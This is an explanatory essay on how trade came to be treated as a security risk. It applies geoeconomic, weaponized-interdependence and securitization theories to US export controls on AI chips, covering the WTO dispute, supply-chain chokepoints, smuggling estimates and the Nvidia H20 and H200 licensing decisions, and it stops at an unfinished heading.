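# Economic interdependence as a security issue, and the export controls on AI chips

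## How trade came to be treated as a security risk

Economic interdependence means that countries rely on one another for goods, money and technology, so cutting ties would hurt both sides. For most of the post-Cold War period, Western governments saw it mainly as a source of wealth. Many now also see it as a danger, and the two largest economies control exports accordingly. The United States requires licenses to export AI chips, and China requires them to export rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons.

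An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, about 2,800 by China's count, and a separate Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and individuals who may receive controlled items only under licence (Jaffe 2026, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). For some buyers, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal, which makes the licence requirement almost a ban.

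An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses performance thresholds to decide which chips to restrict, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The US government cites national security as its reason, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the aim as holding back both the military and the commercial systems of potential adversaries. A trade official in the 1990s would have found it strange to include commercial systems.

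### From shared gains to relative gains

That official would have learned that trade makes all countries richer by letting each concentrate on what it does best and buy the rest, and that trading partners have more to lose from a war. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the best-known academic account of interdependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They used the term "complex interdependence" for relations in which many channels besides foreign ministries link two societies, military security does not automatically outrank other issues, and the governments do not use force against each other. They meant this as an ideal type, and warned that in a lopsided relationship the less dependent side holds power over the other. Governments mostly drew the hopeful lesson. Quah (2026) writes that the system promised win-win outcomes as the norm and a drift toward democracy, but never equal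 prosperity. In *The Changing Logic of International Economic Law*, Moraes (2024) quotes a head of the World Trade Organization (WTO) who declared in 1999 that "our independence is best guaranteed by interdependence."

Roberts, Moraes and Ferguson argued in *The Geoeconomic World Order* (2018) that this arrangement was giving way. They extended the argument in *Geoeconomics* (2018) and *Toward a Geoeconomic Order in International Trade and Investment* (2019). The American strategist Edward Luttwak coined the word "geoeconomics" in 1990 to describe the mixing of "the logic of conflict with the methods of commerce." He expected states to compete with capital and market share where they had once used armies. Roberts and her co-authors think he was right but made the forecast too early.

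They contrast an older order with a geoeconomic one, and describe the shift with a phrase borrowed from the political scientist Michael Wesley, the "securitisation of economic policy and economisation of strategic policy." In the older order, trade officials and security officials worked largely separately. The United States had set up the forerunner of its trade representative's office in 1962 partly to move trade policy out of the State Department, and after the Cold War its security experts concentrated on terrorism and on countries such as Iraq, which mattered little to the American economy. In the geoeconomic order, governments weigh security and economics together. They used to look at absolute gains, meaning whether the country was richer than before, but now look at relative gains, meaning whether it gained more or less than its rival. Governments also used to see interdependence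 as good because specialisation raises efficiency, but now see it as a risk because a foreign supplier can withhold a critical part or tamper with it.

A small example shows how the same trade can look good by one count and bad by the other. Suppose the leading economy produces 100 units and its challenger 60, and an agreement would add 5 to the leader and 10 to the challenger. They end up with 105 and 70. Both are richer, but the leader's margin has shrunk from 40 to 35. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put the judgement into a formula in 1988:

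U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. At k = 0 the agreement is worth 5 to the leader. At k = 1 it is worth nothing, and when k is above 1 the leader does better to refuse. The formula also applies to export controls. If a ban costs the leader 2 in lost sales and the challenger 6 in lost growth, both are poorer, but the leader's U is −2 + 4k, which is positive when k is greater than one half.

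Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher toward adversaries than toward allies, which fits the history Roberts and colleagues tell. The Soviet Union was a military rival but could not compete economically. Japan was a strong economic competitor in the 1970s and 1980s, but it was an ally. China is both a strategic and an economic competitor, a combination the United States had not faced for most of the history of the international order it built.

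The older theory held that trade produces peace. Roberts and her co-authors raise the possibility that a long peace under one dominant power instead makes deep trade possible, as under Britain from the 1870s and the United States after 1945. The dominant power supports free trade while it does not fear its rivals' growth, but trade makes those rivals richer. If this account is right, open trade gradually weakens its own political support.

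### Why the change came, and what should follow

The three authors date the change from 2008, think it had taken clear shape by 2018, and name three causes. The first is a shift in economic power. The United States and China both gained enormously from open trade, but China gained faster, and the financial crisis of 2008 discredited the American model and encouraged Beijing to ask for a larger role. The second is growing inequality inside the rich countries, where many voters blamed free trade for this and elected politicians who promised to reverse it. The third is the difference between a market democracy and an authoritarian state that directs much of its economy, which breeds suspicion and gives each side a ready justification for it. In October 2026 a senior US trade official was still accusing Beijing of seeking global dominance in entire industrial sectors while keeping a non-market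 economy, according to The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

Roberts and colleagues leave open how much of the suspicion is warranted. They accept that some threats are real, such as espionage through compromised supply chains. They attribute the rest to "othering", in which a group strengthens its identity by defining who does not belong. One of their examples is an essay by Jeff Colgan and Robert Keohane that urged Washington to "other" authoritarian countries, including China, even at a modest economic cost. Keohane had described complex interdependence forty years earlier.

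Anger over lost factory jobs helps explain tariffs, which protect domestic producers. Export controls on AI chips instead take customers away from American firms, so the shift in relative power and the rivalry between systems explain them better.

The authors drew four predictions from this account, one of which was that governments would stretch the meaning of national security. The Trump administration had already declared in its December 2017 National Security Strategy that "economic security is national security," and it cited security when it put tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018. The European Union has moved the same way. Moraes notes that its rules for screening foreign investment cover the media and that its industrial strategy treats access to medicines as a matter of security.

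They also expected multilateral rule-making to shrink to subjects outside the rivalry, with each power writing rules for its own sphere of like-minded or dependent states. Third countries and private firms, they expected, would be pressured to take sides. An episode in April 2023 bears on both expectations. At a WTO meeting, China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to confirm an alleged agreement to curb chip exports to China (Taipei Times, 2023). Such an agreement would be rules made by a few governments outside the WTO, and Washington had been urging its allies to adopt measures like its own.

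Roberts, Moraes and Ferguson's remaining prediction was that both great powers would invoke the security exceptions in trade agreements and then deny that any international body has the authority to review the claim. The chip controls are a fairly direct test of this.

### The security exception and China's complaint

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of WTO law, contains a security exception in Article XXI. A member may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns traffic in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations." The United States reads the words "it considers" as leaving the whole judgement to the member. WTO panels, the groups of experts that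 hear trade disputes, have concluded that they may at least check whether one of the listed circumstances exists.

In December 2022, a WTO panel ruled on the US steel and aluminium tariffs and did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency, Kanth (2022) reported in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*. Washington rejected the ruling and said it would keep the tariffs.

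Days later, on 12 December, China opened a WTO case, DS615, against the chip controls that BIS had issued that October. It began by requesting consultations, the talks that must precede any panel (*Estados Unidos*, 2022). China's main claims rest on two articles of the GATT. Article I requires a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country to give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member, and BIS treats chips bound for China worse. Article XI forbids export restrictions other than duties and taxes, including restrictions that work through licences. China also complained that BIS had told certain companies to halt shipments before it published the rule.

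To support these claims, China argued that the United States was protecting a commercial lead and calling it security. It pointed to the US export control statute, which makes it national policy to maintain American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Jaffe recounts that China added in a September 2023 addendum that the controls go beyond what Article XXI permits.

In its reply of January 2023, the United States agreed to consultations but described national security questions as "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO, and claimed the authority to decide for itself what its essential security requires. The American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), repeated the reservation a month later in a letter whose only other purpose was to admit Taiwan to the consultations.

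Lawyers disagree about who would win. Jaffe calls it a surprisingly close call whether the controls breach Articles I and XI, and whether Article XXI would excuse them. Kim (2025), writing mainly about American chip subsidies, reads the panels as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. The chip controls would probably fail that standard, since the two countries still trade heavily. Washington might do better under the clause on supplying a military establishment, because armed forces also use advanced chips. Any panel would also have difficulty applying Article XXI because it assumes that a judge can tell a security motive from an economic one. Under the geoeconomic theory, a government that regards its economic lead as part of its security has both motives at once.

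A complainant may ask for a panel if talks fail to settle the matter within 60 days, but the dispute had not reached that stage when Jaffe published in 2026. Even a victory might achieve little, because the losing party can appeal to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, which has no members to hear the case. The United States has blocked appointments to it for years, and all seven seats were empty by 2022, when the WTO counted 25 appeals waiting. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again declined, saying that the Appellate Body had created obligations the members never agreed to (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). China has continued to make its case in public. In June 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export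 controls in the name of national security (Xinhua, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*, 2026).

The United States acted in DS615 as the theory predicted, but this was easy to predict because Washington had taken the same position over the 2018 steel tariffs. The case is less helpful on China, because Beijing's support for international review is natural for a complainant and is little evidence of how it would defend its own controls.

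### An old connection

Critics of the theory can reply that economics and security were never separate. Bhatt (2026), in *World Rethinks Geoeconomic Calculus in a More Contested Era*, cites the economic policy analyst Josh Lipsky's observation that geoeconomics has long been normal for countries from Brazil to India to Türkiye. Western countries have also restricted trade for security reasons. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained under the new GATT that American export licensing discriminated against Eastern Europe. Cuba's delegate answered that Article XXI overrode Article I, and the members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. That same year, the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate controls on exports to communist countries.

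Roberts, Moraes and Ferguson concede much of this. They call their contrast stylised and confine it to trade and investment treaties. They write in *Geoeconomics* that security was present in those treaties as a premise, because governments justified open trade partly by the peace it would bring, and as an exception that governments rarely used. The everyday rule was efficiency and non-discrimination. A later dispute supports them. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export restrictions on rare earths at the WTO in 2012, Article XXI played no part in the case, although the metals have military uses. The qualified claim therefore holds up, but it is about a difference of degree, and mostly about the United States. Some countries had always mixed trade and security, and what changed for them was that the largest economy began to do the same.

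Geoeconomic theory explains why rival states came to see trade as a danger. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence explains how a state that controls the hubs of an economic network can coerce those who depend on the network. The Copenhagen School's theory of securitization explains how officials persuade an audience to accept an issue, such as AI chips, as a threat that justifies measures outside normal politics.

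## How control of a supply network becomes a means of coercion

A large economy can refuse to trade with a rival, but the rival can often buy the same goods from someone else. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by Farrell and Newman, argues that the rival's ability to do so depends on how the networks that carry money, data and goods are structured. If most traffic passes through a few points, a government with authority over those points can hurt countries that buy little from it directly.

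Keohane and Nye looked mainly at pairs of countries, and they expected lopsided networks to even out as new links filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman expected these networks to become more lopsided.

### How hubs form

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, a physics paper of 1999, showed that hubs can arise without any plan if newcomers prefer nodes that already have many ties. Under this rule, called preferential attachment, a newcomer links to node i with probability

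Π(k_i) = k_i / Σ_j k_j

where k_i is the number of ties node i already has and the sum runs over all nodes. Take four nodes with 6, 2, 1 and 1 ties. The sum is 10, so the largest node draws 60% of new links and each of the smallest draws 10%. If newcomers chose at random, every node would draw 25%.

Nodes that join early gain far more ties in this model, because a node's ties grow with the square root of t/t_i, where t is the present step and t_i is the step when the node joined. If each newcomer brings one link, a node that joined at step 100 has about 10 ties by step 10,000, and one that joined at step 400 has about 5. By step 40,000 they have about 20 and 10. When Barabási and Albert let newcomers choose at random instead, almost no nodes became very highly connected.

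Preferential attachment explains why hubs appear, but not why some become near monopolies. Even when the largest node in the example gains the next link, its share of ties falls from 60% (6 of 10) to 58% (7 of 12), because the newcomer's tie also counts toward the total. Farrell and Newman therefore add other mechanisms. Some services become more useful to each user as more people join, which economists call a network effect. Busy firms also improve with practice, which attracts more customers. Once a hub exists, a challenger needs both a better product and many users willing to switch at the same time.

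These hubs are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States, which led the innovations behind the latest wave of globalisation. To exploit a hub, a government needs legal or physical authority over it (jurisdiction) and laws and agencies that can give orders to whoever runs it (domestic institutions). The government can then gather information about others from what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect). The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else.

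### Two cases, bank messages and the internet

Banks arrange international payments by sending messages through SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury then used the records to trace terrorist financing.

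The chokepoint effect came later, in 2012. In February a US Senate committee backed language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union banned SWIFT from serving the banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU or the United States could have done this alone. The United States had strong institutions, but SWIFT was based mainly in Europe, under the jurisdiction of the EU, whose institutions were slow and fragmented.

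The United States could use the internet to monitor other countries, but it did not cut them off from it. Much of the world's data passed through American companies and cables, and the PRISM programme let the government compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners. The government had few legal means of ordering those companies to exclude a country, because it had committed in the 1990s to letting the industry regulate itself.

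Both cases fit the theory, though the internet case is the weaker test. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests, so the United States may have lacked the wish to cut others off as well as the means. The SWIFT case poses a different difficulty, because the United States evidently needed allied consent less than it had seemed to in 2012. When it left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and threatened new sanctions, SWIFT again dropped key Iranian banks, despite European objections.

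### The hubs of the AI chip network

A handful of companies dominate each stage of making an AI chip. Nvidia is the leading designer, but it has American competition. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Designers lay out circuits with specialised software from three main suppliers. Factories print the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light.

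Most chip designers own no factory and hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. These shares cover all kinds of chips, so they understate TSMC's position in the advanced processes that AI chips need. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed close to the processor to supply data quickly. The HBM revenue shares in the table come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and total 101% because of rounding.

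| Stage | Main companies | State with direct jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia; Google with Broadcom | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence; Siemens EDA | United States; Germany through Siemens |
| Lithography machines | ASML, sole seller of the most advanced type; Nikon and Canon for older types | Netherlands; Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%; Samsung 5.9%; SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan; South Korea; China |
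| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%; Samsung 33%; Micron 18% | South Korea; United States for Micron |

Market leadership can pass from one company to another in the same country. SK hynix's share of memory revenue fell from 58% to 50% in one quarter, but the combined share of the two South Korean companies rose.

The United States thus has direct authority over design and most design software, and over a minor part of memory. Its institutions give it more control than the location of the industry does. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS may regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. It can also change its rules and its Entity List without first inviting public comment. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule that postpones one of the agency's controls until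 January 2027, sets out these powers. The United States never had comparable powers over the internet.

### One chip from Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, which lets US authorities restrict some sales by factories in other countries. If a company in China designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, the designer, the foundry and the shipping route are all outside the United States. An embargo on US exports would not cover that sale, but the rule can if the foundry uses US technology or equipment.

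Under the rule, a chip counts as a direct product of controlled American technology if a major piece of equipment on its production line derives from that technology. Practically every advanced factory has such equipment, for example machines that etch or deposit thin layers of material. If the chip also exceeds the BIS performance threshold and is going to China, the foundry needs a BIS licence before it ships the chip from Taiwan, and BIS will probably refuse. A foundry that ships anyway risks fines and the loss of the American machines, spare parts and software that keep its factory running.

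The controls depend on the foundry knowing, or finding out, who the buyer is. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of silicon for its AI chips from TSMC in violation of the controls. In November 2026 BIS made it harder for foundries and packaging companies to clear chips from designers it has not approved.

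The rule makes the chip controls more than an old-fashioned embargo between two countries, which would have left China free to order the same chips in Taiwan. Farrell and Newman make the same comparison for SWIFT, arguing that Iran could have turned to other partners if the United States and Europe had been able to close only their own markets.

### Why the allies matter

Farrell and Newman expect states to need one another's cooperation when a network's hubs lie in several jurisdictions. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, his introduction to a 2021 Brookings volume, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued, however, that a central position in a network gives a state enough leverage to make multilateral cooperation unnecessary.

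The case of chips supports Farrell and Newman more than Drezner. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a claim over an ally's exports, but customs officers in Taiwan and South Korea control the ports, and American inspectors need permission to visit a factory abroad. The rule also covers only goods with a sufficient link to American technology. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could try to design American parts out of its machines, and if it succeeded, only its own government could stop a sale. In the memory chip market, Washington has direct authority over Micron, which accounts for 18% of revenue, but must rely on the foreign direct product rule or on Seoul for the rest.

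Chipmaking machines matter most because they determine what China can make for itself. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, found SMIC stuck at the 7-nanometre process, which TSMC had brought into mass production in 2018, and attributed this to American and allied controls on equipment. If the Netherlands had kept selling advanced lithography machines to China, American controls on other tools would have slowed SMIC less. Drezner's point still holds in a weaker form, because American pressure can help persuade allies to cooperate, as it did when the European Union acted against Iranian banks in 2012.

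### What BIS can see

Licensing lets BIS collect information as well as refuse exports, because applicants must state what they want to ship, to whom and for what use. The November 2026 rule extends this disclosure to some sales that need no licence. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transactions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

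This is a much weaker panopticon effect than the one SWIFT gave the Treasury. Banks send a new message through SWIFT for every payment, whereas a chip works for years after leaving the factory without sending any data back. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Even Nvidia, which designed them, had to visit more warehouses before it said that it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

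ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses restricted computing power unless suppliers are required to identify their customers. Cloud computing can be monitored more closely than a chip sale because a data centre operator deals with its customers continuously. But reporting requirements burden legitimate buyers, and foreign governments may object to American oversight of data centres on their territory.

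### How many chips get through

Estimates of how many restricted chips reach China are uncertain because successful smuggling leaves little evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

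Epoch AI reached that figure in two ways. It added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the volume each handled, which gave a median of about 700,000. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, which Epoch AI had to guess, partly from data on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

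Two other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the flow in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000, and a ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not fully independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI took parts of its market model from the same work.

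SemiAnalysis, which measures chips by the electric power they need, makes a larger claim. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The Tom's Hardware article *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the figure is 750,000.

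SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, so it has sources that outsiders lack but also a commercial interest in striking findings. Much of its evidence is available only to subscribers. The published evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times as many servers coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they go first. The firm concedes that ordinary servers account for some of the gap. It infers that the shipments include AI chips because servers on some routes have average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, and it estimates the value for 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

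Public documents alone show far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and separately found Chinese universities and institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. It says these totals almost certainly understate the real volume. Grunewald, who also worked on the think tank's estimate, uses a broader measure. He attributes almost half of China's AI computing power to smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Remote use was generally legal until November 2026, so his figure includes some use that the rules allowed.

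A chokepoint that lets through a third of the target's supply can still raise the target's costs. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. For buyers who pay that much, the control works like a heavy tax, though part of the proceeds goes to smugglers.

### Do chips fit the theory?

Drezner warned that analysts were calling almost everything "weaponized", and that the theory holds only in some parts of the world economy. He considered network effects the main condition for it to hold. Some parts of the chip industry meet this condition better than others. A company that orders from TSMC gains little directly when others do too. It orders there because TSMC has built factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and has spent decades learning to run them. ASML's position also rests on engineering knowledge that rivals have not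 matched.

Chip design is the exception. Developers write AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and each new program makes Nvidia's chips more useful to later buyers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and treats this as a bottleneck alongside manufacturing.

This distinction matters for how long American power will last. A country can replace SWIFT only if it persuades thousands of foreign banks to move with it. Replacing a foundry takes money, engineers and time, which a determined government with a large home market can supply by itself. Yet Drezner also observed that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally less vulnerable to disruption, which suggests that replacing a foundry will be slow. Farrell and Newman count learning by doing among the forces that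 create hubs, so chips fall within their theory, though not at its centre.

Drezner also cautioned that network hubs make attempts at coercion more likely but don't guarantee that the target gives in, and that sanctions work best when the demands are clear. The chip controls mostly deny China a capability, and the United States has not named a concession that would end them. They have achieved little as coercion, but they can succeed at denial without any change in Chinese policy.

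Farrell and Newman themselves worried that overusing a chokepoint would drive buyers to alternatives. Suppose foreign chips are worth 10 a year to a buyer and domestic ones 6, and a cut-off would leave a buyer who relied on foreign chips with nothing. If p is the chance of a cut-off, foreign chips have an expected value of 10(1 − p), and the buyer does better with domestic ones once p exceeds 40%. Each use of the chokepoint leads the target and other potential targets to raise their estimates of p. Subsidies and practice also make domestic chips more valuable, so a smaller risk justifies switching.

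There was already an example by 2019. The United States had cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, and the Chinese government appeared to respond by reconsidering its reliance on foreign chips. Drezner adds that the action nearly bankrupted ZTE, which Washington had not intended.

Farrell and Newman thought the United States had more to fear from its allies than from its adversaries, and they cited Drezner's earlier argument that American power over networks would erode fastest if allies defected. Allies control other hubs or could build them. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean chip toolmakers and memory companies lose sales to China when they follow American rules, and they have the skills to make equipment and parts that those rules would not cover.

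## How the United States made AI chips a matter of national security

Congress gave BIS its current powers in 2018, but the agency did not restrict AI chip exports to all of China until 2022. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, developed securitization theory to explain such decisions.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

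Wæver introduced the idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), and he, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They started from the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people can perform an act by speaking. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. Likewise, a minister who calls something a security threat is claiming a right to deal with it by special means.

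Securitization, in their sense, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. A speaker, usually someone in authority, claims that a "referent object", the thing said to deserve protection, may not survive without an extraordinary measure, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. The audience may be the public, a legislature or other officials. If it rejects the claim, the speaker has made only an attempt, or "securitizing move". The three authors require fairly little for success. Enough people must accept the threat to make emergency measures defensible, even if the government never takes them.

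Desecuritization moves an issue from emergency treatment into ordinary politics or bargaining. Wæver usually preferred it because talk of survival cuts debate short. Such talk also distorts priorities. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) contrasts terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year but have never been used to justify wars or mass surveillance.

Buzan and his co-authors thought that economic threats seldom count as security threats by themselves. Competition works only if firms can fail, so a market economy treats bankruptcy as normal, and even the loss of a whole industry rarely endangers a country's survival. The exceptions are losses so deep that people go without necessities, and losses that weaken something outside the economy, above all the armed forces. By this reasoning, American officials had to connect chips to military power to make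 them a security issue, because lost sales or market share would not be enough.

### The largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

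A lead is an unusual referent object because it can shrink by degrees, whereas a state or a population either survives or does not. Sullivan did not say how large the lead had to be to be safe. His goal also depends entirely on relative gains.

BIS made the military connection three weeks later, on 7 October. Its rule, which JD Supra (2022) described as complex and far-reaching, required licences for powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In its announcement, the agency said China used such items to produce "advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction", to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses.

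The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the formula:

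TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The new limit was 4,800, with lower limits for chips with a lot of computing power in a small area. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so it now far exceeded the limit.

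The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the 2023 package would keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), the press expected further updates at least once a year. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls to "impair the capability" of countries and companies of concern to produce advanced chips.

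### A rule that lost its audience

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. The rule divided countries into three tiers with different access to American chips. It also covered the weights of some closed AI models, the numbers produced by training, which the developers keep private. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the aim was to keep advanced AI away from "malicious actors" while supplying buyers who accept security conditions. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, quotes Biden officials calling the measures "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

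The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Nvidia and several foreign governments objected. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. The new administration thus still considered China's access to AI chips dangerous, but not that of most other countries.

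BIS made the announcement in a press release, and the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. A year after the announcement, the GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) considered whether it fell under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules.

### Selling chips to a rival

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay under the 2023 limits. The chip's TPP is only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it reversed course. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales, and its competitor AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that sales would keep Chinese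 developers dependent on American technology.

Critics attacked the payment as well as the sale. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned against setting a precedent that rewards the government for granting licences. Lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

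On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. Trump said that the sales would support American jobs and protect national security, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Supporters added that American chips would take customers away from Huawei. Democratic senators said that the H200 would help China's military build deadlier weapons and carry out more effective cyberattacks. On the day of Trump's announcement, federal prosecutors made public a case about smuggling H100s and H200s to China, and told the press that such chips were important to modern armed forces.

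BIS wrote the policy into its regulations in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now reviews licence applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that the order will not use factory capacity needed for them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

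The exporter may also send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, so the licence limits China's gains relative to those of the United States. If Nvidia has supplied 600,000 H200s in the United States, it can apply to sell up to 300,000 to China.

The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country. A Chinese company could therefore obtain H200s more easily for Shanghai than for Jakarta. This may be because the earlier presumption was meant to stop purchases through third countries.

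BIS justified the sales by citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It also exempted the rule from a deregulation order, saying the rule's main direct benefit was to national security. Sullivan's successors were now using the American lead to argue for selling some chips, three years after he had used it to argue for withholding them.

### Remote access

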